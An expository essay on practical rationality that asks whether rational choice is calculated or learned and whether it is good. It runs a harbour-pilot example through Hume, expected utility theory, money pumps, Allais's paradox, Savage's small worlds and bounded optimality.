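# Practical rationality: whether it is calculated or learned, and whether the rational is the good

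## The two questions and the terms they turn on

Practical rationality is rationality in deciding what to do, rather than what to believe. Philosophers, economists and psychologists all have theories of it, and they disagree about two things. The first is whether an agent makes a rational choice by working it out or by having learned to make it through long practice. The second is whether a rational choice is also a good one, either for the person who makes it or morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) defines practical reason as the capacity for "resolving, through reflection, the question of what one is to do". That definition is standard, but the words "through reflection" favour the view that the agent works the choice out, and some people who decide very well hardly reflect at all.

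Suppose a harbour pilot has to bring a ship in before dark, and two channels lead to the berth. The short one saves three hours but crosses a shifting sandbar; the long one is deep all the way. The chart pilot uses his charts and tide tables to calculate the depth over the bar at four o'clock, subtracts the ship's draught, estimates the odds of running aground, and weighs the damage that would do against the three hours saved. The veteran pilot, who has made the passage thousands of times, looks at the colour of the water and the way the swell breaks, and takes the long channel. If a deckhand asks her why, she says the bar looked wrong.

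Suppose both pilots choose the long channel, and that it is the sensible choice. Is either of them more rational than the other? Suppose also that the ship may be carrying medicine for the town's hospital or smuggled weapons, and that the pilot may know which. The cargo doesn't change the depth of water over the bar or the skill it takes to judge it. Skill in navigation can't settle whether a pilot who brings the weapons in safely has chosen rationally, or whether he has chosen well.

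### Calculation and learning

To calculate is to derive a choice, at the time of choosing, from a representation of the options and their likely consequences. Here, a choice comes from learning when past experience has changed what the agent notices and is disposed to do, so that the agent can choose without deriving anything. The distinction depends on what produces the choice at the time, since anyone who can calculate once had to learn how. In the chapter "Of Reason and Science" of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined reason as "nothing but reckoning", the adding and subtracting of the consequences of names, and also held that nobody is born with it and that people acquire it through hard work.

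Hobbes's version of the two pilots is two men with the same natural dexterity with weapons, one of whom also has a science of where he can strike or be struck in every possible posture. Hobbes called the first man's ability prudence, which comes from experience, and the second man's sapience. He thought both were useful but only the science was infallible. He also warned that a swordsman who trusts the false rules of a bad fencing master gets himself killed, and he thought people with no science are better off relying on their natural prudence than reasoning from false rules. Similarly, a pilot who calculates perfectly from last year's chart of a moving sandbar can still run aground.

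Plato had made an earlier and bolder claim for calculation in *Protagoras*, where Socrates argues that people choose badly between pleasures and pains because a near pleasure looks bigger than a distant one, as near objects do. An art of measurement, he says, would correct the appearance. He concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is a kind of ignorance. The argument depends on the premise that the good is pleasure, which Protagoras at first resists. Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, started from practice instead, arguing that people become just by doing just acts, as builders become builders by building. He thought general rules of conduct were too inexact to settle particular cases, so agents must judge for themselves what suits the occasion, "as happens also in the art of medicine or of navigation".

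The question of whether rational choice is calculated may be about what goes on in the agent or about the standard by which we should judge the result, and people often talk past each other because of this ambiguity. One can hold that a calculation determines the right choice without holding that anybody should perform it. Bentham, in *The Principle of Utility* (1789), set out a procedure for adding up the pleasures and pains that an act produces, but said that nobody should expect people to go through it before every moral judgement; they need only keep it in view. On such an account, the veteran pilot can be perfectly rational because her choice matches the one that the sum would have given.

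### Ends, and what Hume thought reason could do about them

An end is what an agent acts for. Aristotle gave health as the end of medicine, a vessel as the end of shipbuilding and victory as the end of strategy. Most ends serve further ones. A pilot wants the deep channel so that the ship will arrive, and wants it to arrive so that the owner will pay. A final end is something the agent wants for itself and not as a means to something else. One pilot's final end might be her children's happiness, and another's might be the satisfaction of making a passage well.

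Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. The view that practical reason does nothing more is usually called Humean, after David Hume, who argued for it in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Mathematical reasoning, he said, relates ideas to each other and affects conduct only by helping us judge causes and effects, as when a merchant adds up his accounts to find out what sum will pay his debts. Causal reasoning tells the merchant what leads to what, but this knowledge moves him only if he already cares about the cause or the effect. Reason alone therefore cannot move the will. Since only a contrary impulse can restrain a passion, reason cannot oppose a passion either. Hume concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

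Hume's second argument was that passions cannot be false because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent anything. Being angry, he said, is a state like being thirsty or more than five feet tall.

This leaves two ways for a passion to be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the agent may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, Hume says, the fault lies in the judgement and not in the passion. Reason can correct the smuggler's pilot if he misreads the tide table, but it cannot show that he is wrong to want the guns to arrive.

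Hume famously says that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. In the same paragraph he makes a less famous but equally important remark, that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's own lesser good to one's greater good. Hume therefore separates rationality from both morality and the agent's own interest. Many later writers who call themselves Humeans have wanted to separate it only from morality.

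Hume faults the agent who is mistaken about the means. Modern instrumentalists add that a pilot who wants to bring the ship in, knows the tide is falling, and dawdles anyway has broken a requirement of reason, which Hume does not say. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that a requirement to take the necessary means would itself be an objective norm, binding on people whether or not they care to comply with it. They add that scepticism about every form of practical reason may be closer to what the historical Hume intended.

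### Good for whom

The good is what is worth pursuing. Something can be good for the agent, meaning that it makes the agent's life go better, or morally good, which also depends on what happens to other people and what the agent owes them. The two often diverge. A pilot who lands the weapons for a large fee may do very well for himself while doing wrong. Another pilot may act admirably but lose his life if he risks the short channel in a storm because the hospital has run out of medicine.

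Another sense of "good" makes the link between rationality and goodness look easier to establish than it is. A post on OUPblog describes someone who will be punished for thinking rationally. In one sense it would be good for this person to think irrationally, but according to the post, rational thinking is still good in another sense, because it is always good *as thinking*. That may well be right, but in that sense the smuggler's pilot also did something good, since he thought well about the tide. The old dispute is about whether rationality secures the agent's good or the moral good, and it isn't settled by showing that the pilot thought well.

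### Coherence and reasons

Philosophers use "rational" for two different things. One is coherence, which means that an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together. Suppose a pilot intends to reach the berth by six and believes that only the short channel will get her there in time, but does not intend to take it. We can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing anything about the harbour. The same is true of a person, described by Wallace and Kiesewetter, who judges that they should get back to work on a conference paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. This second failure is traditionally called akrasia, or weakness of will.

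The other achievement is responding to reasons. A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not it coheres with what the agent wants. The hospital's shortage of medicine is a reason to bring the ship in, and the fact that the weapons will kill people is a reason to turn it round. We have to look at the world as well as the pilot to find out whether the pilot responds to these reasons.

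An agent can be coherent without doing what the reasons favour, or the reverse. The smuggler's pilot may have intentions that all fit together and still ignore the strongest reason bearing on what he does. An exhausted pilot might underrate how badly the hospital needs its delivery and conclude that she ought to go home and sleep. If she then finds that she cannot leave and brings the medicine in, she is incoherent, because she acts against her own judgement, but she does what the reasons favour.

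Coherence also doesn't determine how to resolve a conflict, though reasons often do. The pilot who intends to arrive by six but does not intend to take the short channel can become coherent either by deciding to take the channel or by giving up on six o'clock. If the bar is dangerous and nobody needs the cargo tonight, the reasons plainly favour being late. Philosophers still disagree about whether coherence has any authority apart from such reasons.

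Two complications about reasons will come up again, and the first is ignorance. Judith Thomson imagined someone who flips a light switch in a dark office and, through a series of coincidences nobody could have foreseen, causes a dangerous flash in the house next door. Similarly, if there is an uncharted wreck in a harbour channel, there is a reason to keep out, but a pilot who enters with no way of knowing about the wreck is not irrational. So people who say that rationality consists in responding to reasons should mean reasons the agent could know about.

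The second complication is more contentious. Internalists about reasons, following Bernard Williams, hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with some motivation the person already has. If they are right, a smuggler who cares nothing for the victims may have no reason to turn back, and much of the difference between coherence and reasons disappears. Externalists think that the victims' deaths count against the delivery whatever he cares about. The definition of a reason given above follows the externalists' usage, but it is not an argument for their view.

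### Describing, predicting and prescribing

People may also want a theory of rationality to describe how a person decides, predict what the person will do, or prescribe how the person should decide. The same formula can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, one might claim that a pilot maximises expected utility, meaning that she picks the act for which the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, have the highest sum. This is false as a description of how the veteran decides, since she doesn't multiply anything, but it might still predict her choices very well. If it predicted them badly, someone could still reply that she ought to choose differently.

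Drolet and Suppes, in *The Good and the Bad, the True and the False*, describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the programme with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, 22% did. This is strong evidence against the view that people have settled preferences over outcomes and consult them, but not against the view that they should.

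The opposite danger is a theory that nothing could count against. Some economists infer a person's preferences only from that person's behaviour. Almost any behaviour, including the dawdling pilot's, then counts as an attempt to maximise expected utility. The theory gives less advice the more behaviour it accommodates, because an "ought" that nobody could possibly violate is not really an "ought", as Wallace and Kiesewetter explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

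### Four positions

Answering whether practical rationality is calculated or learned does not settle whether the rational is the good. Every combination of answers has had serious defenders or practitioners.

| | Aimed at the good | Silent on the good |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | Bentham: add up the pleasures and pains of everyone affected | Modern rational choice theory: do what best serves the preferences one has |
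| Learned | Aristotle: acquire good character by acting well, repeatedly | The psychology of conditioning: past rewards and punishments shape behaviour |

Bentham begins with one person and takes account of how intense each pleasure or pain is, how long it lasts, how certain and how near it is, and whether it is likely to bring more of the same or of the opposite. He strikes a balance and repeats the exercise for everyone else whose interests the act affects. The people whom the weapons will wound therefore enter the sum. A rational choice theorist does arithmetic of a similar kind on the pilot's own preferences, and the wounded enter only if the pilot cares about them. The theorist may privately think gun-running wicked. The theory neither affirms nor denies it, which is why the table has "silent" and not "opposed". (Bentham belongs in the top row because a calculation is his standard, even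 though he excuses people from doing it every time.)

In the bottom row the contrast is subtler, because both cells involve repetition. Aristotle observed that playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones. Because repetition alone has no aim, he insisted on the right practice from early youth, and on learners coming to take pleasure in the right things. Psychologists of conditioning do not need that requirement. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell. In a 1950 experiment that Drolet and Suppes report, rats readily learned to choose water with saccharine over plain water, though saccharine has no food value. A strict behaviourist will call a stimulus good for the animal only in the sense that the animal approaches it, and can explain in the same terms how the smuggler's pilot acquired his skill.

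Drolet and Suppes want to base an Aristotelian account of rationality on conditioning. They propose that to be rational is to have good habits, which narrow the options before a person chooses, and that associations then select among the options left. In support, they report a survey in which 575 adults picked their own three best and three worst habits from a list of twenty. Agreement was high. Among participants under fifty, all 55 who marked regular smoking put it among their worst habits, and 136 of the 139 who marked meeting deadlines put it among their best. But the wording of several items, such as watching television "too much" or being "too critical" of friends, already implies a verdict, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Even real agreement about which habits are good would not show that repetition tends to produce good ones, since the smokers also acquired their habit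 by repetition.

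## Choosing by calculating expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of what the chart pilot is doing when he weighs depth, odds and damage. He needs a list of his options, the outcomes that each option might lead to, the probability of each outcome if he takes that option, and a utility for each outcome. In symbols, the expected utility of an option a, summed over its possible outcomes o, is:

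EU(a) = Σ p(o given a) × u(o)

He then takes the option with the highest total. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, write this last step as a short program that goes through the options one by one, keeps the best so far, and returns it at the end. The program has to evaluate every option, so it is practical only when there are few.

### Where the utilities come from

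Which choice has the highest expected utility depends on how far apart the utilities of the outcomes are, as well as on their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Briggs describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. If we change the utilities to 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

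Money is a poor measure of how much better one outcome is than another. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance of 20,000, but a pauper could not. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used gambles to measure these differences instead.

The pilot's case shows how this works. He likes arriving early best, arriving late less, and running aground least. Give early arrival a utility of 1 and grounding 0. Now ask him what chance of arriving early, with grounding as the alternative, would be exactly as good to him as arriving late for certain. If he says 80%, late arrival has a utility of 0.8. Let g be the chance of grounding in the short channel:

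EU(short channel) = (1 − g) × 1 + g × 0 = 1 − g

EU(long channel) = 0.8

The short channel has the higher expected utility only if 1 − g is greater than 0.8, so the chance of grounding must be below 20%. The pilot should take it at a 5% risk, where its expected utility is 0.95, but not at 30%, where it is 0.7. A pilot carrying urgent medicine might accept a 50% chance of arriving early in place of certain lateness, and he should then take the short channel at any risk below 50%.

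So far the pilot has learned nothing new from the sum, because the short channel with a 20% risk of grounding is the gamble we asked him about. Calculation becomes useful when the options are more complicated. Suppose he could start across the bar, taking soundings, and turn back if the water gets too shallow. He may have no opinion about this plan until he does the sum. He thinks it gives him a 70% chance of arriving early, a 25% chance of arriving late and a 5% chance of running aground. The expected utility is 0.7 + (0.25 × 0.8) + 0, or 0.9. The plan is better than the long channel, and better than crossing without soundings if the risk of grounding that way is above 10%.

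### The axioms and the theorem

Nothing so far explains why a rational agent should multiply and add. The pilot could instead pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and would then always take the long channel. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason for the sum without assuming it at the start. They began with an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and laid down four conditions, or axioms, on those preferences:

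- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then the agent likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, the agent also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C, as long as the chance of C is the same in both.

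Airiau and Grandi's *Uncertainty & Decision* writes independence as the condition that A ≻ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, where ≻ means "is preferred to". Suppose the harbour master might close the port, in which case the ship will anchor outside the port, whichever channel the pilot has chosen. Independence means that the pilot's choice between the channels should not depend on how pleasant the anchorage is.

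Continuity looks wrong to many people because they think no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson reply that the same people would accept a small chance of death by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

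The proof shows where the multiplying and adding come from. By continuity, every outcome is as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. This is how late arrival got its utility of 0.8. By independence, replacing an outcome in a larger gamble with its matching simple gamble leaves the larger gamble just as good. In the plan to take soundings, the 25% chance of late arrival becomes an extra 20% chance of early arrival and an extra 5% chance of grounding. The whole plan is then as good as a 90% chance of early arrival and a 10% chance of grounding, so its expected utility is 0.9. Once every option is in this form, the agent only has to prefer the higher chance of the best outcome.

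The choice of 0 and 1 for grounding and early arrival was arbitrary, like the choice of 0 degrees (Celsius) or 32 degrees (Fahrenheit) for the freezing point of water. If we multiply all the pilot's utilities by 4 and add 1, early arrival has a utility of 5, late arrival 4.2 and grounding 1, and the short channel still has the higher expected utility only when the risk of grounding is below 20%. The theorem fixes the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, so any other utility function that represents the same preferences has the form a × u + b, where a is positive.

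So utility numbers alone can't be compared between people. Steele and Stefánsson imagine two people with identical preferences about holidays. Their utilities could be the same even though one finds the best destination a dream come true and the other finds it the best of a bad lot. This leaves open whether utility measures anyone's welfare at all.

The theorem is proven, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. People disagree about whether rationality requires the theorem's axioms, and about what the theorem means for someone who has to choose.

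### Choosing as if one had calculated

The theorem derives utilities from preferences. If the veteran pilot's preferences satisfy the axioms, some set of utilities fits them, and she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. It does not follow that she calculates expected utilities, or that she would be more rational if she did. If utilities only represent preferences, the long channel has the higher expected utility because she prefers it, not the other way round.

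Briggs explains that we can conclude she must be calculating without noticing only if we assume that anyone whom we can represent as having certain probabilities and utilities really has them. This assumption is doubtful because the same preferences also fit other representations, including some in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent does not maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argued in 2011 that we cannot use theorems of this kind to establish what utilities are or to justify the rule that we should maximise them.

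We can still judge choices by the rule without asking anyone to calculate, as Bentham did with his own sum. Weirich points out in *Rationality* that spending hours on a single chess move may take the fun out of the game, and that it is sometimes appropriate to decide spontaneously. By this standard, the chart pilot has an advantage over the veteran only in cases like the plan to take soundings, where he has firm preferences about simple gambles and needs to extend them to a complicated one. Even then, a veteran who has tried the manoeuvre often enough may not need to calculate.

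Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probabilities, as a roulette player does. But nobody can give the pilot the exact chance of grounding on a bar that moved last week. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences. He proposed that an agent who would rather stake a prize on one event than on another thinks that event more likely. If the pilot would rather bet on clearing the bar than on drawing a card that isn't a spade, he thinks the chance of grounding is below 25%. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his six axioms, exactly one assignment of probabilities fits them, and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

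A drawback of Savage's result is that the agent must have preferences among acts that nobody could perform. Briggs's example is an act that brings total bliss to everyone in every possible state of the world, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity.

### Money pumps

The best-known argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), describes an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, which is less prestigious and pays only slightly more. For the same reason, he prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays a lot more. The dean charges him $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the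 associate post, and $20 to swap that for the full professorship. He now has the offer he started with and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the same swaps.

An academic who knew the dean's plan could avoid this. He would foresee that if he took the associate contract, he would then pay to get the full professorship back. Giving up the assistant post would therefore leave him with the full professorship and less money, which he likes less than the assistant post. So he would make one swap and then keep the assistant post.

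Gustafsson accepts this objection and changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a small payment to leave the academic alone with the full professorship. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to exchange the professorship for the associate post, and if he refuses that, for the assistant post. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take the assistant post. He likes that post less than the associate post, so he would accept the associate post when it was offered. Refusing to pay would therefore leave him with the associate post, and he prefers the full professorship even after a small payment. So he pays, even though he foresees everything that would follow and could have kept the professorship without paying by refusing every offer.

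Defenders of resolute choice, such as Edward McClennen, hold that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. The academic could resolve to refuse all three offers. But when the dean offers the assistant post, the academic would have to turn down something he prefers. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense, because if keeping to a plan matters to him, his preferences should already reflect that. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on the outcomes still within reach. Someone who rejects that assumption can have cyclic preferences and keep his money, but he will sometimes have to choose what he likes less.

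The academic could also say that having the full professorship after paying for it, when he could have kept it without paying, is a different and worse outcome than the one we described. Gustafsson answers that if any difference in description counts, no series of choices could violate an axiom. He therefore separates two outcomes only when it is rational to care about the difference. That is reasonable, but it means that a theory meant to judge only whether preferences are consistent must also include a view about what is worth caring about.

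Even a successful money pump shows only that something is wrong with the preferences, not which one to give up. Briggs describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers each step up. But setting 1,000 is agony, and he would rather be back at 0 without the money. Each of these preferences seems sensible on its own.

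The money pump is also separate from the theorem, although people often confuse the two. The title of the Effective Altruism Forum post *There are no coherence theorems* responds to this confusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone who breaks the axioms can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser. Proving that such a person will lose money takes further premises, like Gustafsson's.

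### Options that resist comparison

Completeness is harder to defend. Steele and Stefánsson mention a choice between a career as a dancer and one as a doctor in remote regions. Suppose a woman has thought hard about both and prefers neither, and would still prefer neither if the dancer's pay rose by $100. If she were indifferent between the two careers, the extra $100 would make her prefer dancing. She is therefore not indifferent, and since she has no preference either, her preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

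A defender can reply that the woman choosing between dancing and medicine hasn't finished deciding. This is a good reply to some versions of the argument, such as Briggs's example of an electrician who has never given much thought to whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut. Gustafsson adds that completeness does not require anyone to have already ranked every pair of options. A person needs only a disposition to arrive at a ranking when the question comes up, just as a calculator can work out a sum it hasn't stored. But the woman in the dancing example has considered the question and still has no ranking.

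Gustafsson also offers a money pump against her. Suppose she holds the dancing job with the $100 bonus. Since she does not prefer it to the doctor's job, she may swap. Since she does not prefer the doctor's job to dancing without the bonus, she may swap again, and she has then lost $100. But she may also stop at the doctor's job, in which case nobody has exploited her. Gustafsson concedes this and constructs a longer series of offers in which, he argues, she is rationally required to pay. This argument has ten premises, while his argument against cyclic preferences has six. One of the extra premises is that a series of choices can be irrational only if one of those choices is irrational or the agent's preferences or beliefs are. She could deny this premise and say that each swap is permissible but making both is not.

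According to Steele and Stefánsson, most decision theorists require only that an agent could complete her preferences without breaking the other axioms. A set of utility functions then replaces the single one, and the agent rules out an option if another has higher expected utility on every function in the set. Suppose the pilot knows only that the utility of arriving late is between 0.7 and 0.9. He should take the short channel if the risk of grounding is below 10% and the long one if it is above 30%. Between those figures, he has to decide in some way other than by this calculation.

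### Allais's lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous objection to independence in 1953. In Briggs's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and you choose first between lotteries A and B, then, in a separate problem, between C and D.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
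| B | $500 million | nothing | $100 million |
| C | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| D | $500 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because choosing B risks losing the fortune that A guarantees. They also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of $500 million seems better than an 11% chance of $100 million. No utilities fit both preferences. Suppose $500 million has a utility of 1, nothing has a utility of 0, and $100 million has a utility of y. Preferring A to B requires 0.11y to be greater than 0.10, so y must be above about 0.91, but preferring D to C requires y to be below that same figure.

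The pattern also appears with smaller sums. Weirich reports a version from Kahneman and Tversky in which a person prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both chances by four reverses the preference, which expected utility theory does not allow.

Savage and Howard Raiffa held that people who choose this way are making a mistake. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either lottery in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. This is a strong argument, since a person who draws ticket 11 gets nothing from B or from D, whatever the other tickets would have paid.

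Lara Buchak thinks the choices are rational and the theory is too strict. In her 2013 theory, an option's value also depends on how willing the agent is to accept a risk of something bad for a chance of something good. Getting nothing is equally bad in B and D, but it can count more against B because of what else B might have paid. If she is right, the pilot's calculation for the plan to take soundings is unreliable. He judged certain late arrival to be as good as an 80% chance of early arrival, but he may have valued it partly for the certainty. The plan risks grounding, so it lacks that certainty, and its 25% chance of late arrival may be worth less to him than the 0.2 it adds to the total.

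Other defenders of the theory say that we have described the outcomes badly. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden suggest that winning nothing in B includes a disappointment that winning nothing in D does not. If so, the two outcomes have different utilities and the preferences are consistent. John Broome saw that we could excuse any preferences this way, by redescribing the outcomes. He therefore allowed a new description only where the difference justifies preferring one outcome to the other. We have to decide whether the disappointment of losing a sure thing is worth minding before we can say whether anyone who chooses A and D has violated independence.

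## What calculation costs a limited agent

The chart pilot's sum was short because he had three options and three outcomes. Suppose he plans the whole passage instead. Every ten minutes he can hold his course, turn or slow down, and the next sounding will show either deeper or shallower water. There are six possible histories after one step, 36 after two, and about 60 million after ten. The number of plans grows even faster, because each plan has to include an action for every series of soundings he might get. A ten-step plan covers 1,023 situations with three possible actions in each, so there are 3^1,023 possible plans, a number with 489 digits.

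A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. In *The rationality wars*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through 61 towns, where there are more possible routes than atoms in the universe. But computers have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of stops without listing every route. The pilot can save work too, because if two histories leave the ship in the same place in the same conditions, he needs to work out the best continuation only once. With methods of this kind, a planner who always knows the current state can find the best policy in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

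This helps only if there aren't too many states. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* gives the example of building a sandcastle, where the only facts that matter are whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, which makes four states. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. A child with time for two actions has a 3/8 chance of a castle if she digs and then builds, and a 7/16 chance if she tries building twice, so she should skip the moat. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so thirty facts give more than a billion.

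Littman and his co-authors report a result from their earlier work on planning problems described by listing such facts and how each action changes them. If the planner can always see the current state, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold is EXP-complete, meaning that it can be solved in exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so this one has none either. A faster computer would only let the planner take a few more facts into account.

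Planning is also hard when the planner can't see everything, as when the pilot can't see the sandbar. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning with partly hidden states is PSPACE-complete, which almost certainly rules out a polynomial-time method, though nobody has proved this. If there is also no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a good enough policy exists, according to *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. These results are about the hardest cases, and a particular harbour may be much easier, but they rule out a general method that a limited agent could rely on whenever it had to choose.

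### Savage's small worlds

Savage knew that nobody could apply his theory to everything. In the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, he describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage turns a series of decisions into a single choice of plan. To include what the cook will eat if the omelette is ruined, he divides breaking the egg into the bowl into several acts, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if the egg is bad.

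Savage summed up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, it requires a person to choose now, in full detail, one plan for the rest of their life. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond us, and added that we can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. He took the opposing proverb, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", to mean confining our attention to a world small enough for us to look before we leap within it.

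He could not say how to choose the small world, and suspected it was a matter of "judgment and experience". This concedes a lot to those who think rational choice is learned. The chart pilot's calculation left out the crew's tiredness and the chance that the hospital had already found medicine elsewhere. The pilot may have been right to leave them out, but he didn't learn that from the calculation.

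Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why the restriction matters. Savage's axioms require only that a person's judgements be consistent, and snap judgements usually aren't. Savage's first answers to Allais's lotteries broke the axioms, and he revised his answers. A person reaches consistency by asking what she would think after each piece of news she might receive, and adjusting her judgements until they agree. She can't do that for news she has never imagined. If such news arrives, she may be sensible to think again from the beginning rather than just update her old probabilities.

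Gigerenzer takes a small world to be one in which the agent knows every possible state and consequence in advance. But Savage's passage is about how much work the calculation takes, and his own example, chess, has no unknown possibilities. More computing power helps a pilot who has too many possibilities to work through, but not a pilot who meets one that nobody had thought of.

### Deciding how long to think

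The pilot may try to calculate only as much as is worthwhile, but he will never start if he must first calculate whether each step is worth doing. Suppose he has an hour of daylight left, and working out the tide properly would take twenty minutes. The calculation is worth doing if the likely improvement in his choice outweighs the lost time. To estimate the improvement, he has to consider what the calculation might show and whether it would change his mind. This estimate also takes time, so he has to decide whether it is worth making, and he can then ask the same question about that decision.

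The pilot therefore has to start or stop thinking at some point without having calculated that it is the best one. The stopping point need not be arbitrary, though. The port could study a thousand earlier passages and teach its pilots never to spend more than five minutes on the tide tables. The pilot would then follow a good rule without having to work out that it was good.

### From the best act to the best program

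In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian distinguished four things that people might mean by a rational agent. One is an agent with *perfect rationality*, which at every instant does what maximises expected utility given what it has observed. Such an agent would need no time to think, so none exists in any environment of interest.

An agent with *calculative rationality* eventually finds the choice that would have been best when it began deliberating. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock.

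The statistician I. J. Good described *metalevel rationality* in 1971 as maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort spent deliberating. For each decision, the agent carries out the best possible combination of thinking and acting. The chess program would examine exactly those positions that led it to the best move it could find in time. But finding out which positions to examine is often harder than finding a good move, so this definition is subject to the regress.

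*Bounded optimality* is Russell and Subramanian's own proposal. Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, and E the environments it might face, each with a probability. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L(M)

In other words, it runs the program that does best among those its machine can run. Computation time needs no separate term, because a program that computes for too long acts too late and gets a lower V.

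In their example, a machine has three procedures for choosing an act. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The machine must act when a signal comes, which is equally likely at any moment in the next ten seconds. If it runs the procedures from fastest to slowest, there is a 50% chance that only the fastest has finished when the signal comes, and a 30% chance that the 5-second procedure has finished as well. The expected value is (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.5), or 0.25. Starting with the most accurate procedure gives only 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, because the signal usually comes before it finishes. No other order does better than 0.25.

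Under this definition, we judge an act by the program that produced it. A bounded-optimal chess program will sometimes make a move that a longer search would have rejected. The program is still optimal if every change that would have prevented the mistake would have made its play worse overall. Russell and Subramanian also leave open whether the agent reasons at all, since what counts first is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks", so the veteran pilot could meet their standard by looking at the water.

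Limits can even change which behaviour is rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If players with unlimited memory know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with limited enough memory also have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

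The weakness of bounded optimality is that somebody still has to find the best program. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they don't yet know which is best at chess. They have moved the impossible calculation from the agent to its designer, who has more time and has to do it only once. The answer also depends on the environments and utility function the designer chose. The best program for steering a ship in one harbour may run it aground in another, and a program can be optimal for a harmful goal such as smuggling guns.

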